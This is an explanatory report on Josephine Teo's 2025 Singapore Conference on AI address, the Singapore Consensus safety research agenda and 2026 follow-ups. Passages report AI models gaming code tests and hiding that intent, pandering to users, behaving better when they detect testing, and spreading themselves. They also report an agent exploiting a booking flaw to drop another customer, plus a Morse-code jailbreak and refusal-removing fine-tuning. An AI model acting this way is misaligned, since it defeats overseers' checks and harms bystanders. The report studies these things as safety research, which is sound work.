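# Josephine Teo's address at the Singapore Conference on AI, April 2025

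## What did Josephine Teo say, and on what occasion?

Josephine Teo is Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, responsible for digital technology, the media and much of the government's policy on artificial intelligence. On 26 April 2025 she opened the second Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a meeting that the Singapore government convenes to discuss where AI is heading. The 2025 conference focused more narrowly on AI safety and was also called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (the Exchange). AI safety here means research into how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, through failure, or by pursuing ends that nobody intended. Work on that last problem is called alignment, which means getting a system's behaviour to match human values and intentions.

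The Exchange lasted one day. According to SCAI, over 100 people from universities, companies and governments took part, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media in Singapore, organised it with support from Teo's ministry. The Exchange produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical research on AI safety. The official text of Teo's speech, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), runs to about a thousand words, and much of it is thanks and a list of things Singapore has done. Teo also gives reasons why a country that builds none of the leading AI models should host a meeting on how to make them safe.

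### The first conference and the setting of the second

The first SCAI ran from 4 to 6 December 2023. Its 42 delegates had the job of writing questions rather than answers. The Topos Institute, a research organisation that ran the event with the government, wanted 12 questions, each "foundational yet tractable", as it recalled in *SCAI* (2024).

The list appears in MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), a press release from Teo's ministry. Five of the 12 questions are directly about safety and governance: how to make AI systems reliable, how to govern and regulate them, how to identify the values they should follow and build those in, how to reduce catastrophic risks and present harms when people disagree about how bad each is, and how to test systems for safety. Two more, on disinformation and on fair access and competition, are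 closely related. The other five ask about sharing data, using AI in science, borrowing designs from natural intelligence, education, and adopting AI for social good. Teo's 2025 statement that many of the questions revolved around governance and safety was therefore fair, if a little generous.

She was blunter about risk at the first meeting than at the second. Teo (2023), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*, warned that AI agents acting on their own might work against the interests of human societies. She saw no reason why this could not happen, and said that AI might then threaten the world's existence "as much as water is an existential issue for Singapore". Singapore has little land on which to catch rain and once imported up to 80% of its water. In the 1990s it sent people to the United States to learn membrane technology, and recycled water now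 meets up to 40% of its needs. Teo told this story to explain that Singapore wanted to learn from foreign experts through SCAI and then give something back.

In 2025 she added that the 12 questions had since informed discussion elsewhere, including at the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Four people at the first SCAI sat on that body (Jaan Tallinn, Marietje Schaake, Alondra Nelson and He Ruimin) and were due to fly straight from Singapore to its first in-person meeting in New York, where they could have raised the questions. It is harder to establish whether the questions changed anything the body later wrote, and Teo gave no example.

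The second conference took place exactly a week before a general election and at the same time as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main academic meetings on machine learning. Teo said ICLR had brought some 8,500 participants to Singapore, and she believed it was the first ICLR held in Asia. The government built a Singapore AI Research Week around ICLR, and the Exchange presumably benefited from having so many researchers already in town.

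Ten weeks earlier, on 10 and 11 February, heads of government and ministers had met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where Teo also spoke. She linked that summit with the launch of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. The report surveys the science on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to them. Britain's technology ministry published it with the country's AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The Exchange was to start from the report and decide what researchers should find out next.

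### What a small state can choose

Teo began with the election. She said that citizens in a democracy choose the party that will govern and decide on their behalf, but have no such choice in AI development. Even if people call the technology democratic, she said, citizens are on the receiving end of it, "without much say over who shapes its trajectory".

She then turned to the nation, which does have choices. It can embrace the technology or reject it, prepare or despair, contribute or comment from the sidelines. Teo acknowledged that Singapore may not design the best chips, originate the most sophisticated models or have the widest range of applications. It has chosen to direct AI towards the public good and to give governance the same priority as adoption. She was similarly modest before a domestic audience in July 2026. In her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at SID Digital &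 Tech Forum* (2026), she said that rankings tend to put Singapore third, fourth or fifth in AI, and that the distance to the country one place ahead is "vast".

Teo's step from citizens to the nation is the least rigorous in the address. She complained that voters have no say over AI, and her remedy was for their government to prepare and contribute. That helps Singaporean voters only as far as their government can influence foreign companies. The complaint is also much more accurate for Singaporeans than for Americans, who elect a government that could regulate OpenAI or Google at home. The passage makes more sense as a point about small states than about democracy, and that reading fits what Teo said next.

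### The record Teo offered

To show that Singapore takes governance seriously, she listed what it had done. The oldest item is the Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for companies that use AI, which IMDA (2019) announced at Davos that January. Its two principles are that decisions AI makes or helps to make should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. The framework applies these principles to a company's internal governance, its management of risk when machines make decisions, its operations and its dealings with customers. IMDA called it the first in Asia to give detailed, ready-to-use guidance, a narrower claim than Teo's "among the world's first". A second edition followed in 2020. In May 2024 the government published a version for systems that generate text and images, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024),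 which lists value alignment among the risks that such systems had introduced.

Singapore and its neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) share a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which Teo presented as a way to meet the region's needs cohesively.

Singapore's work with the United States was mostly technical. IMDA has a testing framework called AI Verify, and NIST, the US standards agency, has a framework for managing AI risk. In October 2023 the two agencies published a "crosswalk", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes as a mapping document, showing companies that have adopted one framework how to meet the other's criteria. The work also had some political backing. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, Teo and Singapore's foreign minister co-chaired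 a dialogue on emerging technology with Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser.

Teo cited the June 2024 Digital Policy Dialogue with China and said that "AI safety and governance" was one of its focus areas. MDDI's official account, *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024), mentions governance but not safety. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, and Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, chaired the dialogue in Beijing. Much of the agenda was about commercial data flows. On AI, the two sides agreed to understand each other's governance frameworks better and to encourage companies and research institutions to learn from one another. This agreement is less substantial than the crosswalk with the Americans, which a company could use.

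The last two items are about testing. In November 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that more than 50 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four language models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in other languages. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that they found significant bias, and more of it outside English. The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Teo announced in Paris in February 2025, pairs firms that test AI with firms that have deployed generative AI, to learn how to test it well and to inform future standards. The pilot was ten weeks old when she cited it in April, and its lessons had not yet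 been published.

This is a respectable record, but most of it concerns companies that use AI and want to do so responsibly. Later in the address, Teo worried that the most advanced models are growing less predictable and harder to evaluate. Those worries concern the companies that build AI, and voluntary guidance for a Singaporean bank does little about them. Oddly, Teo left out her strongest example of the cooperative safety research that the Exchange was meant to encourage. Singapore co-leads the testing work of the international network of AI safety institutes, and in Paris she had released a joint report with Japan from that work. According to GovInsider, experts from the network had checked whether the safeguards of language models hold up in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, and against five kinds of harm, including violent crime and prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions.

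### A young science and a falling price

Teo said that Singapore has long held high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, and that it brings the same principle to AI by allowing innovation and putting guardrails around it. But in AI, she said, the science behind the guardrails "is still in its early stages". Regulators can draw on decades of engineering to judge whether an aircraft is safe, whereas there is no settled method for judging the safety of an advanced AI model. That difference is central to the address, since it means a government that cares about governance has to care about research first. Teo noted that the National AI Strategy 2.0, which the government launched during the first SCAI, identifies research as one of three drivers of AI excellence.

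She then argued that the matter had become more urgent since 2023 because AI systems could now plan, delegate and carry out complex tasks, and their use was spreading. As evidence of the spread, she said that the cost of inference (running a trained model) at the level of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had fallen by more than 99% since late 2022.

Teo named no source, but the likely one is Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It reports a 280-fold fall in the cost of GPT-3.5-level performance. Two sentences later, it describes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, as "closing the gap with closed models", the same words that follow Teo's figure. The underlying prices match a series that the research group Epoch AI keeps. "GPT-3.5 level"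 there means a score of at least 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and prices are per million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Date | Model at or above GPT-3.5's score | Price per million tokens | Fall since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | 90% |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, later version | $0.75 | 96.25% |
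| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 97.5% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 99.35% |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 99.65% |

A drop from $20 to $0.07 is a reduction of 99.65%, or a factor of about 286. Teo's claim is correct, and had been for almost a year when she made it.

The figure depends on the starting date. The first tenfold drop took little more than three months, when OpenAI itself released a cheaper model. Measured from March 2023, the fall to October 2024 is 96.5%, short of 99%. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), the chapter with the prices, also contains an error that Teo did not repeat. It gives the period of the whole fall as "approximately 18 months", but November 2022 to October 2024 is about 22 months. That works out to a fall of roughly 21-fold a year, compared with about 43-fold a year if it had taken 18 months.

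Costs have kept falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The decline slows the longer a level of performance has been available, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold after two years. If that slower rate has held for GPT-3.5's level since October 2024, the seven cents would have fallen to about a third of a cent by autumn 2026. This extrapolation is rough and mixes prices per token with costs per question, but the price has clearly fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower fall for leading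 models, of five- to tenfold a year.

They also pointed out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, which qualifies Teo's use of her number. The 99% fall in price by April 2025 was for the ability of a 2022 chatbot, which is not what worries safety researchers. Still, the 2026 figures suggest that an ability which is new and expensive today will be cheap in a year or two. That is the version of the claim that matters for safety, because a high price will not keep a dangerous ability out of many people's hands for long.

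The remark about open-weight models has held up less well. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 8.04% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025, according to the *Technical Performance* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2025 Index. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) put the low point at 0.5%, in August 2024, and the gap in March 2026 at 3.3%. If the two editions' figures are comparable, the gap was already widening again when Teo spoke. It remained far smaller than in 2023, though, and for safety the existence of good open-weight models probably matters more than whether they trail by 2% or 3%, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

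### From questions to a roadmap

"What counts as progress from one perspective, counts as risk from another", Teo said, and she named some of the risks: lost jobs, deepfakes for scams and disinformation, and "unsettling questions on AI alignment with human values and priorities". She said nothing more about alignment. She did recall talking with some of those present about how frontier models, the most advanced of their day, were becoming "more capable, less predictable, and harder to evaluate". But she did not repeat the 2023 warning that autonomous agents might threaten humanity's existence, perhaps because she saw no need to in a room full of people who work on the problem. Someone who read only the address would not learn that loss of human control over AI was a main reason for such a meeting.

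Her last point was that critical research often fails to reach the policy discussions that need it because of a lack of pathways between the two, not a lack of relevance. She said researchers, companies and governments would have to build those pathways together, so the day's task was "to co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". She thanked the eight members of the planning committee, including Bengio, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from North American universities and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

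Teo's address contains two diagnoses that call for different responses. If the science is as young as she said, governments lack findings, and better pathways from research to policy will have little to pass on. If important findings exist but don't reach officials, the urgent job is to translate them, and a list of research priorities is poorly suited to that. Both can be partly true. A ministry can act today on the knowledge that current tests of AI models are unreliable, while researchers look for better ones. But a research roadmap mainly addresses the first problem, and Teo spent her closing minutes on the second. She also gave no example of a finding that policymakers had missed, so it is hard to tell whether they had not heard of it or had heard and preferred to do something else. Where a safety measure would slow down a company or country in a race, it is at least as likely that they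 had heard and preferred something else, which better pathways would not change.

Teo did not say who would act on the roadmap. She promised to "move from questions to action", but the action was to write another document, more specific than the 12 questions. She did not name a funder, a sum, a body to keep the list up to date, or any government or company that had agreed to be guided by it. The only next step with a date was a round table of digital ministers in Singapore a month later, and she hoped the Exchange would serve as a bridge to it. The election may explain some of this, since it was a week away and a minister can't easily announce new spending so close to a vote. The lack of commitments may also have suited the guests, who could agree more easily on what deserves study than on who should pay for it.

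Teo did not use the word "neutral" in the address or claim that Singapore stands between the great powers. The closest she came was to mention work with the United States at the end of one paragraph and the dialogue with China in the next, without comment on either.

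## What did the meeting agree, and how?

The participants agreed on a list of technical problems for researchers to work on, and most of the writing happened before and after the day they met. The eight members of the Expert Planning Committee, whom Teo thanked in her address, wrote a first draft based on the International AI Safety Report and research agendas published by other groups. Participants received this draft as a consultation text, sent written comments and then discussed it in person on 26 April. The revised version came out on 8 May, the date on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a short notice from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI). The revised version also appeared in June on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them.

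Twelve days is quick for a document that more than 100 people had discussed, so the committee's draft probably settled most of the structure. The committee members' own research is easy to find in the document. The part on AI systems with guaranteed safety relies on a 2024 paper that Bengio, Russell and Tegmark wrote with others. The document also has a separate entry for Bengio's proposal to use AI systems without goals of their own as a check on systems that have them. A study from Tegmark's group at MIT appears twice as an example of how to measure whether weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. These are serious research programmes and their leaders were natural choices for the committee, but the space they get is weak evidence of how much the other participants favour them.

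Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all sent people. The listed contributors came from AI companies, from universities and institutes in the United States, Europe and China, and from several national AI safety institutes. Governments took part mainly through those safety institutes, and no US federal agency or Chinese ministry seems to be on the list. Davies's phrase "leaders from 11 countries" therefore suggests more political weight than the meeting had. The contributors also signed as individuals, so their names do not commit their employers or any government.

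### Three areas of research

The Singapore Consensus covers only general-purpose AI. It divides the research into assessing a system's risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems once they are in use. This division is based on defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause harm.

The risks of AI models are poorly measured. Tests are seldom standardised or repeatable, and a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. One system reliably gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release. The authors concluded that current tests cannot show that a model lacks a given harmful ability, which should worry any government that plans to rely on them.

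The Singapore Consensus also calls for ways to let outside auditors test a model without being able to steal it. Ideally, the auditor would have no direct access to the model's parameters and the developer would not know which tests the auditor ran, so neither could take advantage of the other. The paper describes this as feasible, but someone still has to build such a system and decide how much access each kind of test needs.

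Some risks have not yet caused any harm that auditors could measure. Governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late, while those that act early may spend effort on measures that turn out to be useless. The Singapore Consensus suggests borrowing methods from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened.

The first difficulty in development is specifying what a system should do. A chatbot trained to say things users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. In one case, an AI system wrote "let's hack" and found ways to pass the tests of its code without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

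Open-weight models pose another problem. Developers can train them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads one can often undo this with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data. One response is to build systems that lack at least one of three properties: autonomy, breadth of ability, and skill at particular tasks. The Singapore Consensus describes systems with all three as the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is extremely good at one task but has little autonomy or breadth, so it doesn't pose this difficulty.

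Research on control covers ways to monitor systems in use and intervene when something goes wrong, for example by blocking an output, handing a decision to a person or shutting the system down. It is an open question how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Control also includes some research that extends beyond any single system, such as tracing AI-generated content to its source and preparing institutions for accidents and misuse.

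### A test for help with cyberattacks

A company that wants to know whether its new model would help people carry out cyberattacks could run what researchers call an uplift study. Two groups of similar skill try to break into an isolated practice network, but only one group is allowed to use the model. The difference in their success is the uplift, and the company decides beforehand how much uplift is too much. If the participants use the model clumsily, the company will underestimate how much it could help a more skilful attacker.

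If the uplift is too high, the company has to change the model and decide which requests the model should refuse. This is difficult because people defending a network often ask the same questions as people attacking it. An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. The company then trains the model to refuse the requests it has chosen and gets people to try to break the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the company would have to do more, since users can train the refusals away.

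After release, the company watches for misuse. Determined attackers can spread their work over several accounts, and an overly sensitive monitor will block security researchers who look for flaws to fix them. When an attack gets through, testers can learn what they missed from a good incident report.

The later steps depend heavily on the first, because a company that has measured the uplift badly does not know how strict its safeguards and monitoring need to be. IMDA officials make the same point in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI website, calling risk assessment a core priority because it informs later decisions about development and deployment.

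### What rivals can afford to share

The authors argue that companies and countries that compete in AI should work together on some safety research. They call this research an area of mutual interest, which rivals gain from sharing because it gives little competitive advantage. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. Similarly, a company that finds that a new kind of system could help criminals around the world may want its competitors to know, so that they take precautions too. Tegmark told Davies that companies can share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce". The authors also suggest sharing records of serious incidents and of how well different risk management procedures have worked.

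The comparison makes sharing safety information in AI look easier than it is. An airliner crash is hard to hide, and official investigators usually publish what they find. An AI company may be the only one to know that its model did something dangerous, and would then have to volunteer the bad news. Safety is also easier to separate from performance in aviation. Boeing can describe a faulty sensor without helping Airbus build a better aircraft, but some of the best-known work on AI safety has also made models more useful. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

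*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in the same month as the Exchange. The Consensus draws on this paper, which Bengio co-wrote, for its idea of mutual interest, so the two documents are not independent. The paper is more cautious than the Consensus. It considers whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Its answers differ between four kinds of research.

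| Kind of research | What rivals can share cheaply | What could be costly |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Practices that all sides already know | Detailed practices that touch on national security |
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a developer used | Confirmation of claims that a developer has already made | What inspectors learn about chips and security in a data centre |
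| Infrastructure for research | General testing software, such as Singapore's Project Moonshot | Computing power that a partner could use for harmful ends |
| Evaluation of models | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of cyberattack skills, and ways to get the best performance out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged protocols and verification to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluation. Evaluation can reveal a lot because testers have to learn how to get a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a score to aim for. The Consensus warns more briefly that developers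 may want to tell others about a dangerous ability, but the methods for drawing it out could be sensitive.

This is a problem for the example that The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* takes from the Consensus. Competing companies could jointly set a threshold for how much a system can help with cyberattacks, and a system that crossed it in tests would trigger countermeasures. Setting the threshold is a matter of protocol, so it should be fairly easy. But it means little unless both sides measure the help in the same way, and to check that, they would have to compare tests and techniques that they have good reason to keep secret. Without that comparison, a Chinese company would have to trust an American company's claim that its model was below the threshold.

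Verification might help if an auditor could prove that a reported result was accurate without disclosing the test or the model. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that evaluators can at least keep their test data private. Arms control also offers some encouraging precedents. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory and take pictures, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Methods for verifying claims about AI are much less mature, so they are a good subject for joint research but of little use to rivals who want to check on each other now.

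The argument from mutual interest therefore covers less of the list than the comparison with Boeing and Airbus suggests. It works well for incident reports and worst for the most informative tests of dangerous abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added an exception for "areas of sensitive intellectual property".

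### How much of a consensus

Tegmark told Davies that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that the Singapore meeting had shown otherwise. But the disagreement in Paris was between governments, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. In Singapore, individual experts agreed on what deserves research, which does little to resolve the disagreement between governments.

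The organisers also wanted agreement from the start. The Singapore Conference on AI's official web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives the document's aim as "to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of research. The document combines points on which contributors broadly agreed, though not every contributor would necessarily defend every line. It is not binding. It also does not rank the topics or include their costs, which makes agreement much easier. A researcher who wants to understand the inner workings of models loses nothing when a colleague adds watermarks for AI-generated images to the list, but they would have more to argue about if there were money for only one of the two.

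The contributors agreed that researchers should look for better evidence, and on some ways to get it, even though they did not agree on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. They quoted the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider this implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others think it a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. For a scientific agenda, the agreement on evidence is probably more useful than a joint statement that the risk is serious.

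In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA's officials go further and describe the meeting's list of unsolved problems as a roadmap that makes sure locally built AI systems follow "international best practices". A list cannot ensure that, and for several of the most important problems, such as how to keep an open-weight model's safeguards in place, there is no good practice yet to follow.

The list leaves out policy research, although Teo had told participants they would discuss how to turn safety research into "real, effective policy". The Decoder reports that the omission of political questions was intentional. It presumably made the text easier to sign, since American and Chinese researchers can agree that tests of AI models need to improve without agreeing on who should regulate the models. But it also excluded a subject that people in the field consider important. Governance research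 was among the three directions that most excited the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), along with work on the inner workings of models and tests of their behaviour.

In practice, the boundary is blurred. The Consensus includes research on chips that could help verify compliance with international agreements, and on how institutions should adapt to AI systems that act on their own. It mostly omits questions about power and money, such as who may order a test or stop a release, and who pays for the research.

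Published criticism seems to have focused less on the Consensus than on the technical view of AI safety in general. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* summarises a discussion whose speakers wanted work on AI safety to consider its social, institutional and political setting. They were frustrated that the field's leaders lacked diversity and that talk of inclusion was not matched in practice. The discussion was not about Singapore, but some of the complaint applies. All eight members of the planning committee worked at institutions in Canada, the United States, Singapore or China. People elsewhere could comment on the draft if invited, but they did not decide its initial contents.

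The authors answer the charge of narrowness by saying that technical work is necessary but not sufficient. That is true, and a fair defence of a document about technical research. It leaves open how often a lack of technical knowledge is the obstacle to safety. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2026 that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them.

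## What followed from the meeting?

The digital ministers' round table, which Teo had named as the next step, took place in Singapore on 28 May 2025. That morning, Teo told a technology conference that the Singapore Consensus would "form the basis" of the ministers' discussion and shape her and her colleagues' thinking about policy (*Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, 2025). The Consensus seems to have reached the ministers, but it is unclear what they did with it. No statement or commitment from the round table appears to be public, and Teo did not mention the round table when she opened the second Exchange a year later.

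The more definite announcements in the same speech were about other work. Singapore had updated AI Verify to address faults of generative AI, such as made-up answers and leaks of personal data, and had mapped the new version to the American framework. Its AI safety institute would also work more closely with France.

### The second Exchange

The clearest result of the 2025 meeting was a second Exchange, held from 17 to 19 May 2026 at a hotel on the island of Sentosa. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), investment in safety research had to speed up to keep pace with commercial progress in AI, and countries needed to cooperate because their resources were limited. The planning group grew from eight people to 14. The new members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies; Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab; and an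 official from IMDA.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, two more countries than in 2025. It lists people at the American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also took part, as did the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry. No US government agency seems to be on the list. DeepSeek, one of the best-known makers of open-weight models, isn't on it either, which is a pity because so much of the new document is about them.

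The new text adds a fourth research area, societal resilience, to the three from 2025. This means preparing society for the failures and misuse that get past the other safeguards. The text cites the growing number of incidents as evidence that prevention alone is not enough.

They put three problems at the top of the agenda. One is misuse, above all for cyberattacks and sexual images. New models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and some models outscored experts with PhDs on tests of dangerous biology and chemistry. Another is open-weight models, which they estimate are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, defenders have at most a year between when a dangerous ability first appears and when everyone can use it. The last is AI that resists oversight. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards.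 Developers also now use AI to supervise AI, so people may struggle to understand the supervision.

A short guide for officials sorts these priorities by policy area. It is the first part of either document to directly address Teo's 2025 complaint that research fails to reach policymakers. It also separates problems that need more science from those that do not, a distinction ministers can use. According to the guide, the science of child safety is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are setting common standards and getting companies to adopt them. For loss of control, researchers still have to develop tests that work when a model detects that it is being tested. But the Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document" and does not specify what governments should require.

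### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. It sets out ten principles, grouped by stage:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

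Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. One of the incidents that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, later cited shows why this rule is not enough for agents. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that somebody in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list. Limiting the permissions its owner gave it would probably not have prevented this, because the agent exploited a flaw in someone else's software. Monitoring the agent as it worked, with a way to interrupt it, might have prevented the removal.

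The paper acknowledges that the principles differ in maturity. Companies already have tools for some of them, while researchers are still studying the behaviour of many agents working together. The paper also finds that responsibility is spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. This is accurate, but it leaves a person harmed by an agent with no obvious party to hold responsible.

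### A blunter speech

Teo mentioned alignment only once, briefly, in her 2025 address. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that cyberattacks might be only "the tip of the iceberg" and named loss of control as a further concern. She cited studies suggesting that AI agents may try to spread themselves at the expense of safety. The passage is only a few sentences long and is milder than her 2023 warning about the world's existence.

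Much more of the speech was about business. Teo said that Singapore cannot outspend the largest investors in AI, so it will offer an environment of trust, and that safety is "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She argued that companies choosing a site for a research centre, researchers choosing where to work and governments choosing partners should all prefer a well-governed place.

This is plausible for a hospital or a bank, which cannot use a system it does not trust, but less so for the developers of the most advanced models, who need chips, capital and staff more than they need a good regulator. The argument also supports some kinds of safety more than others. Reliability and security help to sell AI, but a rule that delayed the release of a dangerous model would cost its developer money, so a country trying to attract AI companies has a reason to avoid such rules.

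Teo also improved on her 2025 complaint that citizens have no say over AI. She now said that countries may become over-dependent on foreign systems that they cannot fully inspect, and may not even know how a company decided who gets access. She asked developers to take responsibility for products that affect whole societies, and to be open about what their systems can do and what safeguards they have. The speech did not oblige them to comply, but by October Singapore and several other countries had at least asked the leading AI companies directly for more transparency and cooperation against future threats, according to the national security minister, K Shanmugam (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026).

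Teo said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a local research community, to connect the 2026 meeting's discussions with the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and Teo spoke on the second day. GovInsider's account of the event, *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, describes the 2026 Consensus but does not report that Teo presented it or that any other government took it up.

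### Who is paying for the research?

Teo told the second Exchange that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the research projects that the Consensus prioritises. She did not say who had made the offers, how much they were worth or which projects they were for. Bengio and colleagues name no funder either and write only that they hope to inform funding decisions. By early December 2026, no donor seems to have come forward publicly, and no project seems to have started with this money.

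Other funders pay for similar research. In January 2026 Singapore announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, as Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reports. The plan covers all kinds of AI research, and the share for safety is unclear. A national programme offers up to S$1.2 million for each project on AI governance, with work due to begin in January 2026. But AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) dates the grant call to 15 April 2025, 11 days before the first Exchange.

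The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes the closest match in subject, a US$10 million call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The call opened in June, a month after participants at the second Exchange discussed the same problem. A call with that many partners probably takes longer than a month to arrange, so the Exchange is unlikely to have prompted it.

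The closest thing to the joint research that the Consensus recommends is a small fellowship. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* (2026) invited researchers to Singapore from 21 September to 4 December and offered them S$5,000 a month, up to US$30,000 of computing power per project, and mentors from Oxford, Tsinghua, Fudan and elsewhere. Several people from SASH contributed to the 2026 Consensus, and the fellowship fits its aims, but SASH might well have started it anyway.

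### Aircraft, sofas and AI

Teo developed her own thinking during 2026, mostly through a comparison with aviation. In February, Teo (2026) pointed out in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but still has to care how aircraft are built, maintained and guided through the air because millions of people pass through its airport. In the same way, a country that wants to use AI widely has to care about the safety of models it did not build. This explains Singapore's interest better than her 2025 account, which began with voters.

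She added that IKEA tests its sofas by having them jumped on, perhaps 25,000 times, so that parents don't have to. Users of AI cannot test it themselves either, so policymakers must decide which requirements to make mandatory and where industry can organise itself, for instance through insurance. She warned that poorly targeted rules could give citizens a false sense of protection.

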